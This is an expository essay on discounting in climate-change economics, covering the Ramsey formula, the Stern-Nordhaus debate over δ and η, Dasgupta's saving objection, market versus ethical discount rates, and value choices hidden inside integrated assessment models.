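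Dasgupta recalls the economist Robert Solow's observation that, on one interpretation, Rawls's view about the poorest generation is the case of the Ramsey formula in which η is infinite. A planner with an infinite η wouldn't take a cent from the poorest generation to help any richer one, however large the gain. So someone with a δ of zero, who treats every birth date equally, can still refuse to make sacrifices for a richer future solely because of η.

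### One number for time, inequality and risk

Suppose a planner has a δ of zero and expects consumption per person to grow by 2 percent a year for a century. People will then be 7.2 times as rich as they are today. If η is 1, the planner values an extra dollar for one of them at about 14 cents today, because 1 divided by 7.2 is 0.14. If η is 2, the planner divides by 7.2 twice and values the dollar at about 2 cents.

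The formula depends only on how much people consume, so it treats a rich person in 2100 and a rich person today alike. Quiggin illustrates this with two policies. World income was about $7,000 per person when he wrote, and he assumed it would be around $100,000 in 2100, though the Review's growth forecast reaches that level only about a century later. At an η of 1, the first policy, giving up $70 per person today, is worthwhile if it raises incomes in 2100 by at least $1,000. The second policy taxes a person living on $100,000 by $1,000 and gives the proceeds to a person living on $7,000, but 93% is lost on the way, so only $70 arrives. This tax also just breaks even at an η of 1.

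Someone who thinks $1,000 is too little for our great-grandchildren to gain from our $70 could raise η to 2, which increases the required gain in 2100 to about $14,300. But the same person must then approve of the tax even if only $5 of the $1,000 reaches the poor. Because the same η applies to both questions, anyone who is stricter about helping the rich of the future must also be much more generous to the poor of today.

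η also sets the attitude to risk. If extra dollars are worth less to people who already have a lot, then losing a sum hurts more than gaining it helps, and people will pay to avoid a gamble. The higher the η, the more they will pay. The table works out all of this for a few values.

| η | Value today of an extra dollar to someone 7.2 times richer | Share of a transfer that can go to waste when the giver is 5 times richer than the receiver | Share of consumption worth paying to avoid a 10% chance of losing half of it |
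|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 cents | 80% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2 cents | 96% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.3 cents | 99.2% | 12.3% |

Beckerman and Hepburn complain that η is "overworked" because it represents attitudes to both risk and inequality, which can differ. A person may hate risk but care little about equality. They also mention research on happiness which suggests that people mind being poorer than their neighbors, while average happiness hardly changes as a whole society grows richer. If that is right, inequality within a generation may matter more than inequality between generations, and a single η can't express the difference. A utility function that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989 separates some of these attitudes, with different parameters for risk and for the spread of consumption over time. A modeler who used it could be very cautious about catastrophe without also treating an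 extra dollar in 2100 as nearly worthless.

Because η represents several preferences at once, raising it can either strengthen or weaken the case for climate spending. In a world that is sure to get richer, a high η is a reason to spend less on the future, but even a 1 percent chance of economic collapse can reverse that effect. Suppose consumption will most likely grow 7.2-fold over the century but has a 1 percent chance of falling to a tenth of today's level. After such a collapse, an extra dollar would be worth $10 in today's terms if η is 1 and $100 if η is 2. Averaged over both outcomes, a dollar that reaches people a century from now is worth about 24 cents today if η is 1 and about $1.02 if η is 2.

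Dasgupta made this point against the Review in 2006. He wrote that a higher η could mean the world should spend either more or less than the 1 percent of output that Stern's team proposed, depending on whether the dangers of warming outweigh expected growth. He thought only a series of model runs with different values could show which, and he complained that the Review hadn't reported any.

### The saving objection

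Dasgupta rejects an η of 1 mainly because of what it implies about saving. If the welfare of later generations counts fully, and an extra dollar keeps much of its value when it goes to someone richer, people today should be saving an enormous amount for those generations, even without climate change.

His argument uses a very simple economy, in which output is a fixed percentage of total wealth. That percentage, say 4 percent a year, is also the return on anything people save. The best saving rate follows in a few steps:

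1. When a planner has chosen the best possible path, the return on saving equals the consumption discount rate. If the return were higher, it would pay to save more, and if it were lower, to save less.
2. The Ramsey formula then gives 4 percent = δ + ηg, so the best growth rate is g = (4 percent − δ) / η.
3. Wealth grows only through saving. If people save a share s of their output, and output is 4 percent of wealth, then wealth grows by s × 4 percent a year.
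4. Setting the two growth rates equal gives s = (4 percent − δ) / (η × 4 percent).

If δ is zero, the return cancels out and the best saving rate is 1/η. Dasgupta traces this kind of result back to Ramsey's 1928 paper. At an η of 2, people should save half their income. If η is 1, they should save all of it every year, so nobody would ever consume anything.

Stern's δ of 0.1 percent avoids that conclusion, but not by much. With an η of 1, the formula gives a saving rate of 97.5 percent. Dasgupta compares this with Britain's actual rate of about 15 percent and calls it "patently absurd", since the present generation would have to impoverish itself for people who will be far richer. Higher values of η give more reasonable answers:

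| δ | η | Best saving rate when the return is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 24% |
| 3% | 1 | 25% |

A δ of 3 percent solves the problem about as well as an η of 4. Dasgupta prefers to change η because he sees a good moral reason to ask less of the poor on behalf of the rich, but none to discount people for being born later. He thinks Stern's team was very inegalitarian in everything except its treatment of people born at different times, where it was very egalitarian. He recommends an η between 2 and 4.

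Nordhaus found a milder version of the same result in DICE. In Run 2, which used Stern's parameters, the world's net saving rate almost doubled. Consumption would have to fall by about 14 percent, or $6 trillion a year, and Nordhaus asked whether the cut should come from India and Africa. *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, by Smith, distinguishes two forms of the objection. Dasgupta argues that people ought not to save so much, while the economist Martin Weitzman argues that they don't. Weitzman's form belongs with the market evidence because it relies on actual behavior, whereas Dasgupta's doesn't depend on measured saving rates.

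Dietz and colleagues reply that the huge numbers come from leaving out technical progress. In Dasgupta's economy, people can become richer only by saving. If new technology makes later generations richer anyway, people today have much less reason to save for them.

In the textbook model where technology drives long-run growth, the best net saving rate is capital's share of income multiplied by g/r. As a rough estimate, if that share is one third, growth (g) is 1.3 percent and r is Stern's 1.4 percent, people should save 31 percent of their income. That is much less than 97.5 percent, but about three times the 10 percent that the same model gives when δ is 3 percent.

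So technical progress removes the absurd figure but leaves a smaller problem. Dietz and colleagues say that Nordhaus's argument, like Dasgupta's, depends very heavily on ignoring technical progress. This seems wrong about Nordhaus, since his DICE model includes technical progress and saving still nearly doubled.

Dasgupta replies that his model counts skills, knowledge and natural resources as wealth, so people pay for better technology through research and education. If he is right, treating growth from technology as free understates the need for saving. Stern also objected that the model was very artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but said that nobody can tell from a large computer run what effect each parameter has, and that a stark model is the best place to test an ethical assumption.

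Quiggin doubts the 4 percent return. He argues that if the world had an unlimited supply of safe projects paying 4 percent, safe bonds would pay 4 percent too, whereas they paid only 1 or 2 percent. But a lower return changes the result less than he implies. At 2 percent, Dasgupta's formula still gives a saving rate of 95 percent, because with an η of 1 and a tiny δ, the return has little effect on it. The reply based on technical progress is stronger.

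Another option is to use Stern's parameters only for climate policy. Stern's team asked for about 1 percent of output and never proposed that Britain save 97.5 percent of its income. Nordhaus rejects this "dual-discounting" as a roundabout way to force emissions down. He says that if the aim is to keep the climate within safe limits, governments should adopt those limits openly. Stern has since come to favor a temperature limit because of catastrophic risk.

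### What an η of 2 asks of people today

Dietz and colleagues, including Stern, reply that anyone who wants an η of 2 should also favor strong redistribution among people alive now. At that value, if one person has five times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer one, so a transfer from the richer to the poorer is justified even if 95 percent of it is wasted. Few governments act as if they believed this. A critic who raises η to argue for less climate spending, without also calling for much higher taxes and foreign aid, is using the parameter selectively.

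Dasgupta responds to the challenge with a harder case, in which one person lives on $360 a year and another on $36,000. At an η of 2, taking 1 percent of the poorer person's income is as bad as taking half of the richer person's. At an η of 3, it is as bad as taking 93 percent. Dasgupta suspects that few people would accept even the judgment at an η of 2. But he thinks the example is a poor test, because people's views about transfers also reflect worries about incentives, which the example leaves out. This is partly why he relies on saving instead.

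He adds that rich democracies already redistribute a good deal within their borders. In 1976 Stern himself estimated from British income tax rates that η was 2, twice the value his team used thirty years later.

Foreign aid is harder to explain. Schelling noted that rich countries give the world's poor very little, which fits badly with great concern for poor people in the next century. Dasgupta answers that rich countries are largely responsible for the warming that will harm the future poor, but less clearly responsible for poverty today, which has many causes. The distinction is reasonable, but it rests on responsibility for harm, which neither δ nor η measures. A planner who wanted to include responsibility would need something besides the Ramsey formula.

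Dasgupta also accuses Stern's team of inconsistency. He says they took η from studies of how consumers behave, but for δ they ignored consumers and asked moral philosophers instead. He calls this "neither good economics nor good philosophy". Dietz and colleagues write that they tested several values because no discussion of value judgments can be decisive, and they don't claim that theirs are the only defensible ones.

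Their tests show how much depends on η. In the Review's central case, the cost of unchecked climate change was equivalent to losing about 11 percent of consumption. Dietz and colleagues reran PAGE and changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Effect on the estimated loss |
|---|---|
| δ from 0.1% to 1.5% | down 7.8 percentage points |
| η from 1 to 2 | down 7.5 percentage points |
| Single best guesses in place of the full range of possible outcomes | down 7.6 percentage points |

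Dasgupta had said that a higher η could raise or lower the estimate. In PAGE it lowered the estimate because expected growth outweighed the risk of disaster. That result holds only for the disasters the model includes. Dietz and Stern argued in 2008 that such models leave out some of the worst ones, and a version that included more of them could produce a different result.

The changes to δ and η have nearly the same effect because they raise r by nearly the same amount. With growth at 1.3 percent, raising δ to 1.5 percent increases r from 1.4 to 2.8 percent, and raising η to 2 instead increases it to 2.7 percent. But a δ of 1.5 percent is easy to recognize as a moral claim, since it means that people count for less if they are born later, while an η of 2 looks like a fact about how people enjoy money. A reader who checked only δ would find 0.1 percent in both the Review and Nordhaus's Run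 3, and could easily conclude that the two analyses made the same ethical assumptions.

Readers can make the same mistake with Nordhaus's original δ. Critics read his 3 percent as a judgment that future people hardly matter. By his own account, he set η at 1 when he built DICE in the early 1990s because the software of the time couldn't solve the model with other values. With η fixed at 1, he needed a δ of 3 percent to match observed growth, saving and returns.

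## Whether market interest rates can settle the question

Nordhaus's δ of 3 percent came from market data. If economists can observe how people trade present for future consumption, perhaps nobody has to make a moral judgment about how much later generations count. The descriptive approach sets the discount rate from observed market returns and saving behavior. The prescriptive approach sets it from ethical argument about how to weigh people living at different times, as Stern's team did for δ. Kelleher (2017), in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, traces both names to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. He finds the names imperfect because economists in both camps recommend policies.

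### The case for using market rates

Nordhaus argues mainly from opportunity cost, which is what a society gives up when it spends money on one thing instead of another. Kelleher illustrates this with a government project that costs $100 today and prevents $1,000 of climate damage in 100 years. If ordinary investments earn 6 percent a year, the same $100 would grow to about $34,000. The government could instead invest about $3 now, have $1,000 when the damage comes, and keep the other $97. Discounting at 6 percent accounts for this alternative by valuing the $1,000 benefit at about $3 today.

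This argument holds even for someone who gives people a century from now the same weight as people today, because that person should still prefer leaving them $34,000 to sparing them $1,000 of damage. Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus*, quotes Nordhaus's version, in which a country wastes scarce money on wind farms that yield 1 percent while it borrows at 5 or 10 percent.

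Another argument is that a model has to forecast saving and growth as well as judge policies. With Stern's parameters, DICE predicted almost twice as much saving as before, so the model economy no longer resembled the real one. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (which shares its title with Nordhaus's article), Weitzman (2007) objects that people don't behave as if δ were near zero and η were 1. He suggests that most economists would accept a "trio of twos": a δ of 2 percent, growth of 2 percent and an η of 2. The Ramsey formula then gives an r of 6 percent. In Dasgupta's simple economy, people with these values would save a third of their income instead of nearly all of it.

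Weitzman also thinks economists should keep their own ethics out of the calculation. He writes that part of their discipline is to distinguish their own preference for apples over oranges from other people's. He accuses Stern of making "philosopher-king" judgments instead of finding out what the public's behavior reveals. A recent article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Nordhaus's similar charge that the Review practiced "Government House utilitarianism", a term for rule by an elite that decides what is best for everyone else. This complaint is serious because voters never chose a δ of 0.1 percent, and they can reasonably ask why one team's moral views should decide how much they pay.

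### What market rates leave out

Market rates can't represent the wishes of future generations, as Hepburn points out in *Resources*, because only people alive now trade in today's markets. People living in 2150 might pay for a safer climate if they could bid for one today, which suggests market rates are too high. But the Cato Institute article notes that today's poor also have little influence on interest rates, because they save little, and that they tend to need benefits sooner. Including them would push the rate up. Market data can't show how much weight to give each group.

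Interest rates also mostly reflect choices people make within their own lives. As Schelling noted, impatience in those choices is different from caring less about strangers. A person can be very impatient for a holiday and still think it wrong to make a grandchild pay for one. Goulder and Williams (2012), in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, say that the δ in a welfare function spanning generations generally differs from an individual's time preference.

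Market rates also differ by asset. Weitzman puts the return after inflation at about 1 percent on short-term US Treasury bills and about 7 percent on a broad index of shares. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $370 billion today at 1 percent and about $1.2 billion at 7 percent. The first value is about 320 times the second, while the values produced by Stern's rate and the 5 percent in Nordhaus's example differ by a factor of 33. In 1992 the economist William Cline used a rate of 1.5 percent and defended it by citing Treasury returns. Nordhaus answered that the return on the whole economy was the right benchmark.

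In finance theory, the choice between the two rates depends on how a project's payoff moves with the economy. An investor should discount the benefits at roughly the return on shares if the project pays off mainly when the economy is doing well, and at the safe rate if the payoff is unrelated to the economy. Most climate models treat damage as a share of output, so the benefit of preventing it grows with the economy, which points to the 7 percent rate.

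Weitzman thinks modelers adopted this form mostly because it was convenient. Losses of coastline, tropical farmland and wild landscapes may have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. He calculates that if the correlation between the benefits and the economy is 0.5, the rate for a century from now is 1.7 percent, close to Stern's. So the choice among market rates depends partly on a very uncertain factual question about climate damage.

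The gap between safe and risky returns makes it hard to infer δ and η from market data. Weitzman set δ at 2 percent, η at 2 and average growth at 2 percent, and let growth vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Under these assumptions, the standard theory predicts a safe return of 5.9 percent and a return on shares of 6 percent, a gap of 0.1 percentage points. The actual gap is about 6 points, and when he wrote, thousands of articles had failed to produce an agreed explanation. The Ramsey formula that economists use to infer δ and η from market returns therefore explains those returns poorly.

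The opportunity-cost argument rests on the doubtful assumption that somebody can invest money safely for a century and then hand it to the people who suffer the damage. The Cato Institute article quotes the IPCC's observation that no safe assets last as long as climate impacts do. Property comes closest, and *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* (Newell, Pizer and Prest, 2022) cites a study by Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel that compared the price of 100-year leases with the price of owning similar homes forever. The difference is what buyers pay today for the use of a home more than a century from now, and it implied a discount rate below 2.6 percent, well below the usual return on capital.

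Even if the investment is available, a government may not make it. Instead of spending $100 on cutting emissions, it might return the money through a tax cut, and people would then spend it. Later generations would get the damage without the $34,000 the investment would have returned.

The philosopher John Broome raised another difficulty, which Kelleher considers decisive. The market return includes what private investors earn but not the harm their investments do to others. Much of the growth from $100 to $34,000 would come from activity that emits greenhouse gases. An economist has to subtract the value of that damage to find the true return, and valuing it requires a discount rate.

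When a climate project displaces another investment, Kelleher prefers to count the consumption that investment would have produced, minus any harm it would have done, as a cost of the project. This keeps opportunity cost in the calculation, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh consumption at different dates.

### From what people do to what policy should do

Suppose economists solved all these problems of measurement and agreed on one market rate. The argument for using it in climate policy would then run like this:

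1. People alive today trade present consumption for future consumption at r percent a year.
2. Policy should weigh the consumption of people living at different times in the way that people alive today weigh consumption now and later.
3. So policy should discount at r percent.

Step 2 is a moral claim, so no record of interest rates could confirm or refute it, and step 3 doesn't follow without it. Pearce, Groom and colleagues (2003), in *Valuing the future*, call the principle that people's preferences should count a "seemingly innocuous and democratic value judgement", then ask whose preferences should count. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, finds ethical judgments even in step 1, because anyone who describes how "society" discounts has to decide who belongs to society and how to combine its members' different rates. Jodoin (2020), in *Nordhaus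 on philosophy in climate change economics*, concludes that Nordhaus relies on ethical assumptions that he doesn't acknowledge.

Step 2 might still be right. One defense is that a democratic government should act on its citizens' preferences, including the selfish ones. Kelleher reads Weitzman's remark about apples and oranges as a version of this argument. But people who choose apples for themselves also eat them, whereas in climate policy the present generation decides how much other people will have.

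Someone committed to democracy might also want better evidence of people's ethical views than bond yields. People can want a high return on their pensions and still believe that their country owes its descendants a livable climate. Hepburn suggests looking for long-term ethical preferences in social institutions other than the bond market. Such research would still describe the views of people alive today, but those views would at least be about what is owed to future generations.

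Kelleher thinks someone who ranks policies by the present generation's preferences has only one viable reply, which is that economics just works out what those preferences imply and doesn't try to say what is right. He thinks an analyst who takes this position should tell readers so.

### Nordhaus as a forecaster

In his 2019 article, Kelleher suggests that Nordhaus's model does something similar. Nordhaus and Zili Yang had written in 1996 that countries have three reasons to avoid costly emissions cuts. The benefits are conjectural, they lie far in the future, and no single country can do much about warming. On Kelleher's reading, Nordhaus calculates how much countries would cut, given the preferences they already have, if they could overcome these obstacles and stop relying on each other's efforts. The method has four steps:

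1. Assume that governments have used taxes and other policies to bring ordinary investment to the level their societies want. The return on capital then equals δ + ηg.
2. Choose a δ and an η that match observed returns and growth. Infinitely many pairs fit, which is why Nordhaus could change his values several times.
3. Run the model without any climate spending to get a path of future interest rates.
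4. Discount the benefits of emissions cuts at those rates, and let countries cut together until preventing one more ton would cost more than it is worth.

Here δ describes present-day societies, much as a birth rate does. Nordhaus supported this reading in 2008 when he wrote that he chose his parameters to give accurate projections and did not mean them as norms. He also called the Review's ethical reasoning "largely irrelevant for the actual investments and negotiations about climate change". Such a forecast could help negotiators, because countries may refuse or abandon a treaty that requires more than they want to do.

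This reading fits Nordhaus's method better than his advice. He calls the resulting path "optimal" and the policies that lead to it "economically desirable", and readers have taken these terms literally. The committee that awarded him the 2018 Nobel prize in economics wrote of using such models "to devise the right dose of the right medicine". Kelleher quotes Kenneth Arrow's warning that economists who give a technical definition to a word of praise like "optimal" implicitly recommend whatever fits the definition. In 2013 Nordhaus conceded that unless the model includes stronger ethical assumptions, its optimum is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties".

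Nordhaus had made a related concession in 2012, in a discussion with Broome. Broome had drawn a curve showing the best combinations of present and future consumption that the economy can produce. Unregulated emissions leave the world below the curve, so both present and future people could gain. Nordhaus said that if he could go back twenty years, he would separate climate policy, which is about reaching the curve, from distribution, which is about choosing a point on it.

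Nordhaus had already described a way to reach the curve without sacrifice. The present generation cuts emissions, borrows enough to compensate itself, and leaves the debt to the people who benefit from the cuts. Market rates are the right way to check this plan because they determine how large the debt will be. But many points on the curve leave everyone better off than unregulated emissions would. Choosing among them is a matter of distribution, so Kelleher concludes that Nordhaus can't call his own route to the curve optimal.

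### One rate for welfare and another for returns

Goulder and Williams argue that economists have used the term "consumption discount rate" for two different quantities. The first, here called the welfare rate, is δ + ηg, with δ and η taken from the analyst's chosen welfare function. It determines how much present consumption society can give up for a future gain without lowering total welfare. The second, the finance rate, is the return on capital. Economists use it to test whether the people who gain from a policy could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead (the Kaldor-Hicks test).

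Suppose a policy costs $10 today and prevents $100 of damage in 100 years. Let the welfare rate be Stern's 1.4 percent and the finance rate 5 percent.

| Question | Rate | Value today of the $100 | Is the policy worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it raise total welfare? | 1.4% | $24.90 | Yes |
| Could the winners compensate the losers? | 5% | $0.76 | No |

To compensate the present generation, people in 100 years would have to repay the $10 with interest, about $1,315 in all. They gain only $100 from the policy, so they couldn't. People who say the policy makes the world better can therefore be right even if those who call it a poor investment are right too.

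The separation also answers the argument that a model should reproduce observed saving. DICE uses the same function to predict behavior and evaluate welfare, so a modeler who fits it to actual saving can't choose δ and η freely. Goulder and Williams propose using one function, with parameters fitted to behavior, to simulate the economy and another only to evaluate the results. Nordhaus could keep his values in the first and Stern could use a δ of 0.1 percent in the second without changing the predicted saving rate.

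Part of the dispute remains, because whether the government should adopt the climate policy depends on what it would otherwise do with the money, which requires a political forecast. For the same $10, it could add to the capital stock and leave later people $1,315 instead of $100. Goulder and Williams say it should do so if it really has that choice. If the only alternative is to do nothing, it should adopt the climate policy, since that raises welfare.

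When the welfare rate is below the finance rate, society is saving too little by that welfare function's standards. If the government could correct this, higher saving would raise the welfare rate by making consumption grow faster, and would lower the return on capital until the two rates met. This is roughly what happened in Nordhaus's Run 2, where the solver could raise saving. So the saving objection is still a fair challenge to Stern's ethics, but it no longer prevents him from using a realistic model.

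People also have to decide whether the Kaldor-Hicks test or the welfare test matters more. Goulder and Williams find the Kaldor-Hicks test narrower but perhaps less subjective, because it ignores who gains and who loses. Kelleher thinks it is badly flawed. It requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, who are left worse off if that never happens. In some cases both a change and its reversal pass the test, so passing can't show that the world has improved. Anyone who uses the welfare rate instead still has to choose δ and η.

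### How doubt about the rate lowers it

Weitzman was skeptical of Stern's parameters, but he showed that uncertainty about the right rate favors a low one for the distant future. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 6 percent or Stern's 1.4 percent. The rate matters only through its effect on present values, so Weitzman averages the present values under the two rates rather than using the average rate of 3.7 percent. The table applies his method to a dollar at several dates.

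| Years from now | Value today at 6% | Value today at 1.4% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.8 cents | 87.0 cents | 71.4 cents | 3.4% |
| 50 | 5.4 cents | 49.9 cents | 27.7 cents | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.3 cents | 24.9 cents | 12.6 cents | 2.1% |
| 200 | less than 0.001 cents | 6.2 cents | 3.1 cents | 1.8% |

A dollar received a century from now is worth almost nothing today if the high rate is right, so nearly all of its average value comes from the low rate. The longer the wait, the closer the combined rate gets to the lowest one that might be correct. The same thing happens when future market returns are uncertain. Goulder and Williams describe a 2003 study by Newell and Pizer that used two centuries of US interest rates. When rates in the study's model drifted at random, the appropriate rate fell from 4 percent for the near future to 2 percent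 after 100 years and 1 percent after 200. This roughly doubled the expected benefits of preventing climate change.

Hepburn thinks this logic makes the ethical argument less significant. That seems right if the doubt is about future interest rates, which people will one day observe. But Weitzman's example is about whether Stern or his critics are right, and much of that disagreement is moral. Somebody has to set the odds that each side is right. Lowering the odds for Stern's rate from one in two to one in five raises the combined rate for a century from now to 3.0 percent, up from 2.1 percent.

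The calculation also assumes that the size of the damage is unrelated to the discount rate, an assumption Goulder and Williams call highly unrealistic. If the economy grows quickly, climate change can damage more, but the people who suffer are richer, so the discount rate should be higher too.

### Fitting δ and η to market data

Newell and colleagues built their method around this connection. If income per person grows by an average of 1 to 3 percent a year, it could be anywhere from $150,000 to $5 million in 2200. A fixed discount rate would treat a dollar of damage the same in both cases. So they let the rate follow the Ramsey formula, in which it rises and falls with growth, and looked for values of δ and η in market data.

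A single interest rate can't supply both, because many pairs give the same r. To separate them, Newell and colleagues use the way long-term rates decline. Because η multiplies growth, a larger η turns the same uncertainty about growth into more uncertainty about the discount rate. By Weitzman's reasoning, that makes the rate fall faster as the horizon lengthens. The slope of the decline therefore helps to identify η, and the starting level then gives δ. The procedure is:

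1. Choose a near-term rate that the formula must match on average over the first ten years.
2. Take a curve of long-term rates from a statistical model of past interest rates. Their preferred model, by Bauer and Rudebusch, uses data from 1900 to 2017.
3. Take 2,000 possible paths of world economic growth up to 2300 from a separate forecasting study.
4. Work out the curve that each pair of δ and η would produce on those growth paths, and keep the pair that comes closest to the curve from step 2.

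The last column below converts each δ into the weight it gives to the welfare of people living 100 years from now.

| Near-term rate | δ | η | Weight on welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.25 | 90% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.53 | 45% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.86 | 9% |

The method does rule out some values. With a near-term rate of 3 percent, an η of 2 would make discount rates negative after 2260, a much steeper decline than the interest-rate studies suggest. With a near-term rate of 2 percent, the method yields a δ of 0.1 percent, the same as Stern's, without any argument about impartiality.

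But the starting rate is an input. Newell and colleagues decline to choose between 2 and 3 percent, which official guidance and recent research support to different degrees. Moving from 2 to 3 percent halves the weight on people a century away. They use 5 percent as a high case because it is roughly what shareholders earn after tax, which raises the old problem of which market rate to use. It also seems odd that a fall in bond yields should double the moral weight of people not yet born, since yields can fall for reasons unrelated to anyone's concern for them.

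The estimates of δ and η also depend on the statistical model of interest rates. With a near-term rate of 3 percent, the six models the researchers tried give δ from 0.8 to 2.0 percent and η from 0.68 to 1.53. They prefer Bauer and Rudebusch's model, partly because it covers the same years as their growth data. They also trimmed the most extreme growth forecasts and used growth before subtracting climate damage. Using growth after damage would have lowered η from 1.53 to 1.40 in the 3 percent case.

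Newell and colleagues also didn't allow δ to fall below zero. With a near-term rate of 1.5 percent, a δ of −0.1 percent fit best, which would give later people slightly more weight than people alive today. They rejected it because a negative δ has the "wrong sign" for time preference, and they noted that many experts endorse a value of zero. Few people would object to this limit, but it comes from a view about what δ ought to be, and here it overrode the market data.

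## What it means for a value choice to be hidden in a model

A value choice depends on what matters, not only on facts, and it is hidden when someone uses a result without recognizing the choice behind it. This can happen even if nobody is dishonest. The economists who ruled out a negative δ gave their reason in print, but a reader who sees only their final numbers could mistake them for pure market data. Whether a choice is hidden also depends on the reader, since an economist may spot at once what a minister would never notice.

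### Four ways to hide a value choice

Sometimes nobody discloses the value choice. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting emissions, partly because it "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". Nordhaus found no record of any economic analysis accompanying the letter, and the administration published its own analysis almost a year later. Anyone who calls emissions cuts too expensive has weighed present costs against later damage, but the senators had no discount rate to question. Perhaps nobody had calculated anything and the weighing was instinctive.

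A modeler can also disclose the choice where the decision-maker won't read it. The Stern Review defended its δ in an annex to its second chapter, but did not state the rate in the sentences where it announced a loss of 5 to 20 percent "now and forever." Even a determined reader would have struggled to understand the rest, because PAGE was hard for outsiders to analyze.

In other cases the modeler states the choice openly but calls it technical or empirical. Nordhaus, for example, explained that his original value for η came from a software limit and his original value for δ from market data. Someone who hears this explanation has little reason to suspect that the two values together determine how much a loss in 2150 counts.

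The hardest value choices to find are in the structure of a model, where no parameter represents them. Some models divide the world into regions, and if an extra dollar is worth more to poor people, a solver that maximizes total welfare will tend to shift money from rich regions to poor ones. Modelers can prevent this with Negishi weights, which multiply each region's welfare by the inverse of its marginal utility. The welfare of a person ten times richer than another then counts ten times as much if η is 1, and a hundred times as much if η is 2. With these weights, an extra dollar has the same value everywhere, so the solver doesn't redistribute income.

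Mintz-Woo, in *The Ethics of Measuring Climate Change Impacts*, explains that modelers use Negishi weights to avoid judging how income is distributed. But the weights build in the judgment that the current distribution is justified, whatever it is. No one has to enter that judgment, because the program can calculate the weights from regional incomes. The weights also make the reported η misleading. A value of 2 normally expresses strong concern for the poor, but the weights cancel that concern between regions, while the model still discounts benefits to future people for being richer.

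### Who was unaware of what

Stern and Nordhaus both disclosed their discount rates. In his annex, Stern treated η as a value judgment and argued for his choice of δ on moral grounds. Nordhaus wrote that discounting "cannot be buried in a footnote", even though it looks at first like a technicality for graduate courses. He did, however, put the formula that connects δ and η to market returns in a footnote. Economists who read both works could find the numbers, and they soon argued about them.

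Readers of the Review's headline, however, could easily miss that the 20 percent depended on δ, that most of the weight fell on years after 2200, and that "now" didn't mean today. The government had published the Review without having independent experts assess it, so the headline reached the public before critics could explain any of this.

People who read Nordhaus knew where his discount rate came from, but they could miss the moral premise needed to apply a market rate to policy, especially when he called the result "optimal".

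Vecchione (2012), in *Deliberating beyond evidence*, writes that economists are much more aware than policymakers that a model's assumptions reflect values and policy preferences. Beck (2017), in *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary*, supports the claim about economists' awareness. Modelers Beck interviewed and observed recognized that some of their choices were partly moral.

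Policymakers may also have reasons not to look for hidden value choices, since a minister who wants a decisive answer has little use for a list of the assumptions behind it. Vecchione thinks policymakers have long used scientific information to justify policies instead of working them out. Nordhaus recalls that Harry Truman wanted a one-handed economist, who couldn't say "on the other hand", and calls the Review "a Prime Minister's dream come true" because it gave such decisive answers.

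It's fair to say that the Stern Review's headline hid a value choice from many readers, but not that Stern's team hid it from their critics.

### Value choices beyond the discount rate

The argument over δ and η drew attention away from other value choices in the same models. Some of them can change the social cost of carbon just as much.

DICE has a single all-purpose good, so it has to represent a lost wetland as an amount of lost consumption. Economists can estimate that amount from people's behavior or by asking what they would pay to save the wetland. Mintz-Woo lists the single good among a model's factual assumptions. But some environmental thinkers hold that below a certain level of natural services, no amount of consumption can make up for the loss. Market data can't settle that claim, because it is at least partly about what makes a life go well.

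On a less extreme view, nature still gains value relative to goods if goods become plentiful while nature becomes scarce. If it gains 2 percent a year, a planner who discounts goods at 5 percent should discount wetlands at only about 3 percent. Mintz-Woo cites an analysis by Sterner and Persson in which separating nature from other goods greatly raised the social cost of carbon.

A model that measures damage in money also needs a price for deaths. One common method bases that price on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If someone with an income of $50,000 would pay $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the implied price of a death is $5 million. If someone with an income of $5,000 would pay the same share of it, $50, the implied price is $500,000.

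If the modeler adds up these dollars without adjustment, the richer person's death counts ten times as much. If the modeler weights each dollar by its value to the person who loses it, the two deaths count equally when η is 1, but the poorer person's death counts ten times as much when η is 2. Few people would defend either of the unequal results. A modeler who wants every death to count equally at any η has to build that in separately.

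DICE assumes that everyone in the world has the same consumption. Suppose the world has two people, one living on $2,000 a year and the other on $12,000, and climate change destroys 1 percent of their total income, or $140. DICE would record a loss of $70 each. If each person actually loses 1 percent of their own income, DICE's estimate is still close. If the poorer person bears the whole loss, total welfare falls 3.6 times as much at an η of 1, but DICE's estimate would be the same.

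A version of the model called NICE divides each region into income groups. Mintz-Woo reports that concern about inequality then has two opposing effects. It is still a reason against sacrifices for a richer future, but it is also a reason for protecting future people who may be as poor as the poor are today. The balance depends on whether damage falls on people in proportion to their income. This is a factual question that DICE cannot address because it represents people as a single average person.

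Manski (2025) argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists often assume everyone has the same preferences and cares only about personal consumption, partly because this keeps the mathematics manageable. The economist Anthony Atkinson called such devices "avoidance strategies", and Manski's examples include the single representative person and the Kaldor-Hicks test.

The social cost of carbon depends on whose damage a model counts. In March 2017 the Trump administration ordered US agencies to count only damage within the United States. If a country suffers a tenth of the world's damage, counting only that share lowers the social cost from $50 per ton to $5. This tenfold change is slightly larger than the ninefold change Nordhaus got from adopting Stern's δ, and it leaves the discount rate the same.

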